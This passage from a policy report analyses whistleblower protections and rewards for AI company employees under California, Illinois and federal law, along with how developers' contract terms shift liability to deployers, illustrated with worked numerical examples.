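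The Labor Commissioner can request a similar order during an investigation. The company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct, and it may object to giving her access to unreleased models during litigation. A judge could address that objection by ordering the company to keep paying her and vesting her shares without restoring all her access.

If the office wins a final court order for reinstatement and the company wilfully disobeys it, section 98.7 adds a penalty of $100 a day, up to $20,000. That daily penalty is much less than the value of the researcher's shares that would have vested each day in the example, about $2,740. The judge's power to punish contempt is a more serious threat to the company.

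### How long complaints take and how they end

The latest retaliation report on the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Bureau of Field Enforcement Report* page, revised in June 2026, covers 2021. The Labor Commissioner is supposed to send legislators a new one every February. The 2021 figures cover all industries:

| Retaliation complaints in 2021 | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints received | 6,063 |
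| Complaints accepted for investigation | 2,067 |
| Determinations issued | 237 |
| Determinations in the employee's favour | 9 |
| Settlements before a determination | 414 |
| Cases closed | 1,579 |
| Unassigned or backlogged cases | 3,378 |

Employees won fewer than 4% of the determinations, but this understates how well they do because many stronger cases settle. The office reported 483 positive outcomes for employees (findings, settlements and citations), about 31% of the cases it closed. However, settlements reached before a determination averaged only about $7,900. An employer used to settling for about that much may not take a claim for $3 million in shares seriously until the employee hires a lawyer.

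The office often missed its one-year deadline. At least 114 of the 237 determinations (48%) concerned complaints filed in 2019 or earlier. The office held no investigative hearings that year, and by the end of it had taken none of its nine findings for employees to court.

More recent figures suggest that the delays grew. Employees filed an average of 706 complaints a month in 2022, and the backlog reached 4,878 in April 2023, according to CalMatters (2023). At its 2021 closure rate, the office would have needed about three years to clear that backlog, even with no new complaints. Nearly a third of the retaliation unit's 60 positions were vacant in 2022, although legislators then funded an expansion to 94 positions. One lawyer said the office had told attorneys it was hearing cases from five years earlier.

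CalMatters also followed the case of Lizzet Aguilar and three colleagues, who lost their jobs at a Los Angeles McDonald's in September 2020 after complaining about Covid safety. The labour commissioner's office cited the employer, which appealed, and a hearing officer ruled for the workers in February 2023. Aguilar won more than $14,700 for lost hours, as well as back pay and $10,000 in penalties, but months later she was still waiting to return to her old job.

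A delay of that length would be worse for an AI researcher in one respect, because her company might release several new models before the office decided whether the company had punished her for warning about an earlier one. She would usually do better to sue and seek an early order, unless she cannot afford a lawyer or has signed an arbitration agreement.

### Illinois and the federal government

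Illinois relies more on its courts. Employees can call a hotline run by the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Bureau, and since 2025 the Attorney General has been able to sue employers under the state's Whistleblower Act. The Illinois Department of Labor handles retaliation complaints under the wage laws it enforces but does not decide Whistleblower Act claims. If the Attorney General does not take a case, the employee must sue. Employees who win can get reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, up to $10,000 in liquidated damages (a sum that does not depend on proof of the exact loss) and a $10,000 penalty.

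California's Attorney General also runs a whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 lets covered employees use for their reports. The hotline passes on information about violations but is not used to decide whether an employer retaliated.

The federal process resembles California's. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, investigates retaliation under the workplace-safety law and about two dozen other statutes. It asks the employer for a written response, lets the employee answer, interviews witnesses and sometimes mediates, according to JD Supra. If OSHA dismisses a workplace-safety complaint, the employee can ask for an internal review.

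The federal time limit can be much shorter than California's. An employee who complained about workplace safety has 30 days to file with OSHA, according to the California Labor Commissioner's Office's *Retaliation and Discrimination Complaints* page. No federal statute specifically protects warnings about dangerous AI models, so the researcher could complain to OSHA only if another law, such as the one on shareholder fraud, protected her report. Senator Grassley's bill would change this by letting AI whistleblowers complain to the Department of Labor, and sue in federal court if the department took too long to decide.

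OSHA appears to have more staff for its caseload than California did. It opened 3,352 whistleblower cases in 2025 and had 114 whistleblower employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026). That is about 29 new cases per employee. California accepted 2,067 cases in 2021 and had roughly 40 filled positions the following year, or about 50 cases per position. The comparison is rough because the two agencies screen complaints differently.

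The White House has proposed moving 38 of OSHA's whistleblower employees to a new civil rights office, which would handle cases outside the workplace-safety law. Complaints under an AI whistleblower statute could go to that office. Richard Miller, a former labour policy director for House Democrats, told Bloomberg Law that cases moved to a smaller office with less money "are going to rot".

### Publishing a complaint

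California's SB 1047 would have given both the Labor Commissioner and the Attorney General the unusual power to publish employees' complaints. Either official could also have released only a summary or sent the complaint to the Governor.

Publication could have been useful when an employee warned about a danger but the company had broken no law. The state might have had no grounds to sue, but it could have warned customers and other governments before the company released the model. It could also have done so within days, without waiting for an investigation or a judge.

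The speed was also the main risk, because the bill did not require officials to investigate the allegation first, give the company a chance to respond or ask the employee's permission. A mistaken report could have damaged a company before anyone checked it. Even with the redactions the bill required, colleagues might have recognised the employee from the details of a test. Legislators could have reduced both problems by requiring 48 hours' notice to the company, except in an emergency, and the employee's consent to any identifying detail.

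SB 53 contains no such power. It instead requires the Attorney General to publish an annual report, starting in 2027, with anonymised and aggregated information about the warnings that covered employees send. The public may learn that employees reported dangers, but not which company or model they were worried about.

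## Evidence on whether protections and rewards lead employees to report

An AI researcher who reports a skipped test may lose $3 million in shares and wait years for the Labor Commissioner's office to resolve her case. Economists have studied whether employees report more often when the law reduces such losses or rewards them for reporting. Most of the evidence comes from fraud and workplace safety, where there are enough cases to compare. It suggests that both approaches increase reporting to some degree, although AI companies differ in important ways from the companies studied.

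### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each one. They credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

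People or organisations outside the company's management exposed 152 of the frauds. Employees exposed 17% of these, the media 13%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, 7%. Well over a third of the employees hid their identity. Of those who gave their names, 82% said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. Many told reporters that they wouldn't do it again.

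The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet. It also includes only 27 employee whistleblowers.

Dyck and his co-authors used the same data to study the effect of legal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for employees who report fraud at public companies, but the share of fraud cases revealed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%. The economists concluded that the protection had not made employees more willing to come forward.

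That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because one group's share can fall just because another group's rises. Auditors went from 6% of cases to 24% over the same period, after new rules gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Excluding auditors, the employees' share falls only from about 19% to 17%, which could easily be chance in a sample this small.

### Making retaliation less costly

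Research on workplace safety provides better evidence on protection. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the income employees lose if they are dismissed. If fear of dismissal keeps employees quiet, they should complain more when benefits rise. Employees filed more complaints with the safety regulator, and violations and penalties also increased, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

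*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, another version of the study, estimates that a law preventing every retaliatory dismissal would increase complaints by 36.9%. This is an extrapolation from changes in benefits, and no actual law prevents every such dismissal, but the estimate suggests that many employees who know about a hazard stay silent because they fear losing their jobs.

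Reducing protections also seems to discourage reporting. Dahl and Knepper found that employees became more selective about which sexual harassment they reported after North Carolina cut its unemployment benefits, according to the think tank Equitable Growth. The researchers' measure of selectivity rose by 30% relative to nearby states that had not changed their benefits.

US employers can normally dismiss people without giving a reason, but many states adopted an exception that forbids firing someone for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) found that this exception explained 14% of the fall in fatal workplace injury rates between 1979 and 1994. They could not attribute all of that to whistleblowing, because the exception also protected workers who claimed compensation.

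The same study found that statutory protection reduced injuries only when it came with strong penalties. This suggests that California's protections may have little effect unless employees can win large damages in their own lawsuits, because the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000.

### Paying employees to report

Under the federal False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and his co-authors used this law to test whether rewards lead employees to report fraud. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees in that industry are more likely to qualify for a reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

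Health care may differ in other ways, such as having staff who care more about patients' safety. The economists tried to rule out such explanations by comparing health care with other regulated industries, whose employees were no more likely than average to expose fraud. They also found that a smaller share of lawsuits in health care were frivolous.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied 5,138 False Claims Act lawsuits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012. It focused on three federal appeals court decisions, each of which made suing more lucrative in one region of the country. One of them allowed penalties far larger than the damage the fraud had caused. The researchers compared the change in lawsuits in each region with the change in regions where the law had stayed the same.

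Courts in the affected regions received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated the average case for 36.5% longer, and a slightly larger share of cases ended in a settlement. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that whistleblowers were bringing better information. The rise in settlements supports their interpretation, though longer investigations could also mean that the department was short of staff. Whistleblowers were no less likely to raise the problem inside the company before suing.

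The three decisions increased rewards that already existed, so the 6.9% figure does not estimate the effect of a state introducing rewards for the first time. The data also leave out employees who complained to their company and never sued.

Dey and her co-authors then found that companies had retaliated in 79% of cases, according to the employees' own court filings. Whistleblowers' annual income was later about $6,500 (8.6%) lower than that of similar colleagues, while the expected reward was about $140,000. On these figures, the reward would cover more than 20 years of lost income. But they inferred income from the typical income in each person's neighbourhood, which would miss most of what an AI researcher stands to lose in shares.

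Rewards might also deter companies from breaking the law. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. In one early case, a surgeon in Brazil reported a kickback scheme at the medical-device maker Zimmer Biomet, first to the company and then to the SEC. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, the company paid a $30 million penalty and the surgeon received $4.5 million.

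Dodd-Frank's whistleblower provision covered all public companies at once, so Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used companies it affected less as a comparison group. Some states already paid rewards for exposing fraud at these companies because their pension funds had invested in them. After Dodd-Frank took effect, the estimated probability of accounting fraud at other companies fell by 12% to 22% relative to the comparison group. Berger and Lee also found that the earlier state laws deterred more fraud where they offered whistleblowers more money.

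The study covered more than 1,800 companies. It used the F-score, which estimates from a company's accounts how likely the company is to have manipulated them, and did not measure fraud directly. Companies that the state pension funds owned may also have differed from the rest in ways that affected their accounts after the financial crisis. Berger and Lee did not assess what the programme cost.

### Hotlines and publicity

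SB 53 requires large developers to give their risk staff an anonymous reporting channel. The best evidence on such channels comes from Stubben and Welch (2020). *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* analyzes data on nearly two million reports from a company that runs hotlines for more than 1,000 public companies. Companies whose employees used the hotline more had fewer lawsuits and paid less in government fines.

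*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier draft of the research. A company that used internal whistleblowing substantially more (by one standard deviation) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. It did not have more employees reporting to regulators.

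This correlation may not be causal, because well-managed companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, and companies with weaker governance did use their hotlines less. Every company in the data had a hotline, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a law forces a reluctant company to set one up. Its most useful implication is that a developer that receives many internal reports is not necessarily more dangerous than one that receives few.

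Employees must also know that they can report. Heese and Leonelli (2025) found in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that when a regulator publicised its enforcement, tips about nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15%. For an attorney general, a press release about one AI whistleblower case would be an inexpensive way to get more reports, though it might also remind employees of the risks of reporting.

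### What is known about AI companies

There is much less evidence on AI companies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published it after the press exposed its restrictive exit agreements. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but a developer can do that without publishing its policy.

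Two organisations offer help specifically to AI whistleblowers. According to METR, the legal charity LASST runs a defence fund that helps pay lawyers' fees and other legal expenses, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs a contact hub where employees can find support. A defence fund does not compensate employees for lost shares, but it is especially useful in California, where the free alternative is a complaint to the Labor Commissioner's overstretched office.

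The California Attorney General does not have to publish a first summary of employees' warnings under SB 53 until 2027. Even then, a low number of warnings could mean that developers are behaving well, that employees are afraid, or that few people count as covered employees. A confidential survey could help distinguish these explanations by asking staff whether they had seen something worth reporting and what they did about it. Public disputes, such as those over the employees OpenAI fired, are limited, like the fraud data, to people who spoke up.

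### Why fraud is an imperfect guide

An accounting fraud at a large company may pass through several departments, but perhaps only six people know that an AI developer skipped a particular biological-weapons test. If one of them tells the state, the company has only six suspects, so an anonymous channel protects that person much less than it would protect someone who reported the accounting fraud.

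Fraud also leaves a record of lost money that investigators can check, and a court can award the whistleblower a share of what is recovered. An employee who warns that a model might help a terrorist is making a prediction. The evidence from fraud therefore applies better to reports that a developer broke its framework or lied about its tests, which concern past acts. The workplace-safety studies are more relevant to warnings about future dangers, because employees can complain about an unsafe machine before it injures anyone.

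The largest difference between AI researchers and the employees Dyck and his co-authors studied may be the value of their shares. Dyck and his co-authors checked whether employees with a stake in the company behaved differently, but they counted a company as having high employee ownership if its stock options averaged more than $6,699 per employee. An AI researcher may hold hundreds of times that. A researcher with $3 million in shares would lose $150,000 if her report reduced the company's value by 5%, even if nobody discovered that she had made it.

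### The case for and against rewards

None of the enacted state AI laws is known to pay whistleblowers a reward. If a state copied the SEC's percentages, the possible reward would depend heavily on the cap on civil penalties:

| Maximum penalty | Reward at 10% | Reward at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53, one violation) | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $3 million (New York or Illinois, later violation) | $300,000 | $900,000 |
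| $10 million (New York's bill of June 2025, first violation) | $1 million | $3 million |
| $49 million (SB 1047, first violation, $490 million model) | $4.9 million | $14.7 million |

Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the company will dismiss her and she will lose all $3 million of her shares. Her expected loss is $1.5 million. If the state has a 50% chance of winning its case, a reward of 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty has an expected value of $150,000. The penalty would have to be $10 million for the reward to match her expected loss. Rewards based on penalties would therefore give senior researchers little incentive to report unless legislators also restored the higher caps they abandoned in 2025. The rewards could matter more to contractors and junior staff with few shares.

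Supporters of rewards can cite Dey and her co-authors, who did not find that rewards produced worthless claims or led employees to bypass their managers, as critics had predicted. But a False Claims Act whistleblower has to file a lawsuit, usually with a lawyer who gets paid only if it succeeds. That discourages weak claims in a way that an online tip form would not. Even so, fewer than 30% of the lawsuits in the study ended in a settlement.

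More reports also increase investigators' workload. If lawsuits rise by 6.9% and each investigation takes 36.5% longer, the number of open cases eventually rises by about 46%. A state that offered rewards without hiring more investigators could develop a backlog like the Labor Commissioner's.

A more serious objection is that rewards may encourage delay. In an experiment with office workers and managers, Scheetz and Wall found that awareness of the Dodd-Frank programme appeared to make participants more inclined to wait before reporting. Participants were also confused about whether the award depended on the size of the fraud or of the sanctions. Under SB 53, an employee who saw one untested release and waited for three more could raise the maximum reward from $300,000 to $1.2 million. If California also copied the SEC's rule that sanctions must exceed $1 million, an employee who reported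 only the first release would earn nothing. A state could counter this by paying a fixed sum, reduced for each week the employee waits.

Rewards would give developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague, since any employee could profit from reporting a breach. A state could avoid this by offering rewards only for reports of false statements and concealed incidents.

When an employee warns about a danger that breaks no law, there is no penalty from which to pay a reward, but stronger protection against retaliation can still help. Suppose the company thinks the researcher has a one-in-four chance of winning a retaliation case. If the law made it pay $12 million, four times the value of her lost shares, its expected cost would be $3 million, as much as it gains by taking the shares back. Her expected recovery would also be $3 million, equal to her loss. Such a large award would attract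 some weak claims from people who were about to lose their jobs anyway, but the company would pay nothing if it did not retaliate.

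## What the law does with contracts that shift a developer's liability

The threat of damages or a penalty makes a developer more careful only if the developer has to pay. Developers sell access to their models under contracts that can pass much of that cost to a deployer, a business that builds the model into its own product. California courts already refuse to enforce some of these terms. SB 1047 would have added a rule for frontier models, but SB 53 left that rule out.

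### How a contract moves the cost

Four kinds of contract term matter most:

- Under a **waiver**, the customer gives up a claim against the developer altogether.
- A **cap** limits how much the customer can recover.
- Under an **indemnity**, the customer promises to pay if an outsider sues the developer.
- A **forum or arbitration clause** fixes where the two sides must settle their disputes, often before a private arbitrator.

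Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain all four. A customer gives up any claim for losses caused by a service suspension. For other losses, it generally cannot recover lost profits or more than it paid Anthropic in the previous 12 months, even if Anthropic was negligent. It must defend and indemnify Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to the data it put into the model, or to any use that broke Anthropic's rules. Outside Europe, disputes go to a single arbitrator in San Francisco.

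The services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 had a broader indemnity, which covered any claim related to an application the customer had built on OpenAI's models, even if the customer had followed every rule. The agreement also excluded all liability for test versions of products. OpenAI's terms of January 2026 still exclude lost profits, cap damages at a year's payments and require arbitration, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

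In both agreements, the developer also indemnifies customers against claims that its service infringed someone's intellectual property, such as a copyright, but not against claims for injuries to the public. The liability caps in both agreements don't apply to indemnities, so a deployer's promise to pay for an injured person's claim has no upper limit.

OpenAI's terms for US federal agencies do not require the customer to indemnify the company, and their liability cap does not apply to death or injury caused by the company's negligence. Federal agencies generally may not promise to pay an unlimited sum, so OpenAI has to sell to them without an indemnity. A small software firm negotiating with OpenAI has no such rule to cite.

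A contract binds only those who agree to it, so a patient who has never dealt with the developer can still sue it in court for the full loss, and so can an attorney general with a claim under state law. OpenAI's 2025 agreement bans "private attorney general actions", which are lawsuits that private people bring on the public's behalf, not suits by a state attorney general. Caps and waivers limit what the customer itself can recover from the developer. If an outsider sues the developer, an indemnity lets it make its customer cover the cost.

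### The SB 1047 clause, phrase by phrase

The California Legislature dealt with these terms in a single sentence, section 22606(c)(1) of the bill.

| Words in the clause | Effect |
|---|---|
| "A provision within a contract or agreement" | A court could have struck out the offending term and enforced the rest |
| "seeks to waive, preclude, or burden the enforcement of a liability" | Covers waivers and caps, and probably terms that make a claim harder to bring, such as very short deadlines |
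| "arising from a violation of this chapter" | Limits the clause to liability under SB 1047 |
| "or to shift that liability to any person or entity" | Covers indemnities |
| "in exchange for their use or access" | Limits the ban on shifting to people who take on the liability in return for the developer's products or services |
| "including by means of a contract of adhesion" | Covers standard contracts offered on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and negotiated contracts too |
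| "void as a matter of public policy" | The term fails even if the customer agreed to it willingly |

The clause applies only to liability "arising from a violation of this chapter", which greatly limits its reach. SB 1047 let the Attorney General sue over violations but gave injured people no express right to do so. Injured people usually sue under other law, such as negligence or product liability, which the bill did not change. A customer's promise to indemnify the developer against those claims would probably have remained valid.

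A customer could have argued for a wider reading. California courts presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law aims to prevent. If a patient had used a violation of SB 1047 to win a negligence case, the customer could have said that the developer's liability arose from the violation. But SB 1047 was mainly about critical harms, so the argument would have been stronger after a mass poisoning than after a few wrong doses of medicine.

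The clause would have covered damages that the Attorney General won under the bill. In an early version these were damages for "persons aggrieved", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The final text mentioned only "monetary damages", so it was less clear whether the state could collect money for the people a model had hurt. If it could, the developer could not have passed the state's award on to a customer, but it might have been able to pass on an award for the same injury if the injured person had sued instead.

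The words "in exchange for their use or access" exclude insurers, which take on liability in return for a premium, and data suppliers that indemnify the developer in return for payment. A developer might have tried to exploit this by selling access under one contract and buying the customer's indemnity for $1 under another, but a court would probably have treated the two as one bargain.

The clause did not forbid developers from writing such terms, so a developer could have left a void indemnity in its standard contract at little risk. Some customers would have paid because they believed the indemnity was valid.

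SB 53 has no equivalent clause, and neither the final RAISE Act nor Illinois's SB 315 appears to have one. New York replaced the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act before it took effect, so that text never governed a contract.

### What California law already voids

Customers must therefore rely on general contract law. Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's 2025 agreement both specify California law for customers outside Europe, so California's rules also matter to a deployer in Ohio.

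Under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, a contract cannot exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, for wilful injury to another person or their property, or for a violation of law, "whether willful or negligent". The section does not list ordinary negligence that breaks no statute, so courts have had to decide when a contract can excuse it.

The California Supreme Court did so in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). A research hospital had made Hugo Tunkl sign away his right to sue for negligence before it would admit him. The court refused to enforce the waiver because it affected the public interest, and listed six signs of such a transaction:

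1. The business is of a kind that the state generally regulates.
2. Its service is very important to the public, and often a necessity.
3. It offers the service to anyone who meets its standards.
4. It has much more bargaining power than the customer.
5. It uses a standard contract and does not let the customer pay extra for protection against negligence.
6. The customer or their property is under its control and exposed to its carelessness.

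A transaction does not need all six. A small deployer could point to the developer's bargaining power and standard contract, while the developer would reply that businesses can choose between several models or buy insurance. Courts have often accepted replies like the developer's from commercial parties. In *CAZA Drilling v. TEG Oil & Gas* (2006), for example, an appeal court upheld a clause that protected a drilling company accused of negligently causing an oil-well blowout. Courts would therefore probably enforce a liability cap in a deployer's contract if the developer was merely negligent.

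In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that a contract generally cannot excuse gross negligence, which is an extreme departure from ordinary care. The case concerned a child who drowned at a city summer camp. The rule applies whether or not any of the six *Tunkl* signs are present.

In a dispute about barbecue sauce, the court extended this strict approach to caps on damages for wilful injury. New England Country Foods sold a sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's and hired VanLaw to make it. New England Country Foods alleged that VanLaw had secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it to the chain directly. Their contract excluded claims for lost profits, and New England Country Foods said it had suffered no other kind of loss.

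In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.* (2025), VanLaw argued that section 1668 banned only complete waivers, and that two businesses should be free to set their own terms. Justice Liu rejected both arguments. He wrote that legislators had not meant to let parties "privately negotiate how much they are willing to pay to inflict willful injury". He also cited decisions from New York, Colorado and elsewhere that treat caps and full waivers alike when the wrongdoing is serious.

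The decision gives deployers limited help, because few AI accidents are wilful and it does not apply to a simple breach of contract. If a developer merely fails to provide the service it promised, a liability cap can still limit what it owes.

The words "violation of law" in section 1668 could help deployers more. In *Health Net v. Department of Health Services* (2003), an appeal court used them to void a clause that ruled out all money damages for breaking a statute. If a developer's breach of SB 53 harms a deployer, section 1668 may therefore do part of what SB 1047's clause would have done. The deployer would first need a claim under another law, because SB 53 does not entitle it to damages. Courts have also not settled whether a cap on damages, as opposed to a full waiver, is void when the violation was only negligent. The reasoning in *New England Country Foods* favours the deployer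 on that point, but the decision covers only wilful injury.

California law allows indemnities between businesses more readily, since the injured person can still sue the wrongdoer. In *Crawford v. Weather Shield* (2008), the California Supreme Court said businesses are largely free to decide who bears such costs, but a promise to pay for the other side's own active negligence must be especially clear. A promise to cover "any claim related to the customer's application" might not be clear enough if the fault lay in the model. Section 2773 of the Civil Code also voids a promise to indemnify someone for a future act they know is unlawful when they do it.

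### Making a customer repay a civil penalty

Suppose a court orders a developer to pay $1 million for breaking SB 53, and the developer asks a deployer to reimburse it. Under Anthropic's terms, the deployer would owe nothing, because the indemnity does not apply to the extent that the allegation arises from Anthropic's own violation of law. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had no such exception. Its indemnity covered "liabilities, damages, and costs" payable to a third party, so a developer with that wording could argue that a penalty is a liability and the state is a third party.

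A California court would very probably refuse to enforce the indemnity for this purpose. Section 1668 covers even negligent violations of law, and section 2773 covers knowing violations. California also bars insurers from covering penalties that the Attorney General wins under the Unfair Competition Law. In *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999), the California Supreme Court refused to let a company recover punitive damages from its insurer, partly because that would have punished someone other than the wrongdoer.

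The developer's best reply is that it remains responsible to the state, because it pays the penalty itself and only later gets the money back. But section 1668 applies to contracts that exempt someone from responsibility "directly or indirectly", and Liu relied on those words to read the section broadly. SB 53 is too new for courts to have settled the question. SB 1047's clause would have settled it, because a penalty under that bill was plainly a liability arising from a violation of the bill.

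Rules that void liability-shifting contracts do not stop a developer from raising its prices. It could recover $1 million by charging 10,000 customers an extra $100 each, although a competitor that had obeyed the law would not need to raise its prices.

### The AI LEAD Act and the EU directive

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would void many more contract terms than SB 1047. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as in committee. It would make developers liable for harm caused by careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises or unreasonably dangerous defects. It has no compute threshold, and both injured people and attorneys general could sue.

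Section 201 would bar a developer's contract with a deployer from waiving any right or unreasonably limiting liability for such harm, whether the claim arose under the bill or under state law. It would therefore apply to the ordinary injury claims that SB 1047's clause probably did not cover. Attorneys general could also sue a developer just for including a banned term, so a developer would take a legal risk by leaving one in to mislead customers.

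The bill does not define "unreasonably". Capping liability at one year's fees might be reasonable for a damaged database but unreasonable for a death. Section 201 also bans any term that "proscribes" a forum or procedure. "Proscribes" means "forbids", so the ban probably covers a clause that keeps disputes out of court by requiring arbitration. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary also uses "proscribes", which suggests the word is not a mistake for "prescribes".

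Section 201 does not mention indemnities. A developer would argue that an indemnity does not limit its liability, because the injured person can still collect in full from the developer. The deployer would answer that a developer that never bears the cost has in effect limited its liability. The deployer's argument is stronger if it paid the injured person because the developer was insolvent or outside the court's reach. The bill would then entitle the deployer to recover the money from the developer, and a contract requiring it to indemnify the developer would waive that right. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "or shifts" to section 201.

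The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. They can claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product, so a developer can be liable for a defective model inside another company's software.

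Article 15 of the directive bars these companies from limiting or excluding their liability to the injured person by contract. This matters most to people who have accepted a developer's terms, such as chatbot users. The article does not stop one business from indemnifying another, so whether a deployer's indemnity is valid depends on national law.

A company that has compensated an injured person can normally seek repayment from others who are liable. Article 14 of the directive lets a small software maker avoid repaying a company that builds its software into a product, if that company has agreed by contract not to seek repayment. The article does not give large developers this protection, and national courts will have to decide whether those developers can rely on a similar term.

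### A hospital software firm and its patients

Suppose a firm sells hospitals a tool that recommends drug doses. The tool runs on a developer's model, for which the firm has paid $500,000 in the past year. The contract requires the firm to indemnify the developer for any claim about the tool, expressly including claims caused by the developer's own negligence.

The tool recommends overdoses, and patients suffer $20 million in medical costs and lost earnings. A court finds the developer 60% responsible, because it negligently missed a flaw in how the model converts units, and the firm 40% responsible, because it tested the tool poorly. The hospitals are not at fault.

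In California, each wrongdoer is liable for all of an injured person's financial losses, but only for its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. The patients can therefore collect the whole $20 million from whichever company has the money. The table shows how much each company ends up paying, excluding legal costs and assuming the developer can pay.

| Most the firm can pay | If the indemnity is void | If the indemnity is valid |
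|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Developer $15 million, firm $5 million | Developer $15 million, firm $5 million |
| $10 million | Developer $12 million, firm $8 million | Developer $10 million, firm $10 million |
| $30 million | Developer $12 million, firm $8 million | Developer nothing, firm $20 million |

The patients receive $20 million in every case. A rule that voids the indemnity saves the developer's customer up to $12 million if the customer is rich or well insured, and nothing if it has only $5 million. The indemnity therefore most weakens the developer's incentive to fix the model when its customers can afford to pay for the damage.

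Voiding the indemnity may not be enough to make the developer pay its share. Suppose the patients sue only the firm, which has $30 million and pays their $20 million in damages in full. The firm then asks the developer for its 60% share, or $12 million. If the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, the firm may recover only $500,000 and bear the other $19.5 million. A rule that voids indemnities also has to void caps on this kind of claim, or developers can use the caps to reach nearly the same result.

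Under current California law, a court would probably enforce both the indemnity and the cap in this example, because the developer was only negligent and the contract was explicit. The firm would have a much better chance of defeating them if it could show that the developer was grossly negligent or violated a statute.

SB 1047 would probably not have changed who paid the patients, because their claims came from ordinary injury law. If the Attorney General had also won a penalty under SB 1047, the developer could not have passed it on to the firm.

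The AI LEAD Act could help the firm more. If the developer was in the case and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss a deployer that had neither substantially modified nor intentionally misused the model. But the firm designed the dosing tool, so it might also count as a developer and be liable for its own poor testing. The two companies would then have to argue whether the indemnity unreasonably limited the developer's liability.

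The contract's rules on use could matter as much as the indemnity's wording. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, users of ChatGPT for Healthcare must not rely "primarily or solely" on its output when making decisions about a patient. If the dosing firm's contract had a similar rule and doctors followed the tool without checking it, the developer could call that a breach. Use that breaks the rules can require the customer to indemnify the developer under both Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's 2025 agreement.

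A judge might never decide whether the firm's promise is valid. The patients can sue in court, but an arbitration clause would send the developer's later dispute with the firm to a private arbitrator. Courts rarely correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes, so the firm could lose $12 million under a term that a California judge would have refused to enforce.

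## Should liability-shifting contracts be void?

Under current California law, a court would probably enforce the hospital software firm's promise to pay for the AI developer's negligence. Such a promise does little damage to safety if the customer, here the software firm, can see how careful the developer is, but if the customer can't see this and is rich enough to pay for an accident, the developer loses much of its reason to be careful. That is the best economic argument for voiding such promises.

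### Two companies that can each prevent an accident

Suppose the dosing tool has a 10% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm to patients. The developer and the software firm can each take one precaution.

| Precaution | Cost | Cut in the chance of an accident | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests how the model converts units | $300,000 | 4 percentage points | $800,000 |
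| Firm tests the finished tool | $200,000 | 3 percentage points | $600,000 |

Both tests are worth their cost, and together they reduce the chance of an accident to 3%.

Without an indemnity, a court in this example would make the developer pay 60% of the harm and the firm 40%, whatever precautions they had taken. The developer's test then saves it $480,000 in expected damages and the firm's test saves the firm $240,000, so both companies run their tests.

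With an indemnity, the firm pays for everything. The developer no longer saves anything by running its test, but the firm saves $800,000. If the firm can check whether the developer ran the test, it will pay up to $800,000 for it, and the developer will accept anything above $300,000. Both tests then still happen, and the indemnity changes only who pays.

If the firm can't check whether the developer ran the test, the developer can take the money and skip it. A firm that expects this won't pay, so only the firm runs its own test, and the chance of an accident is 7%.

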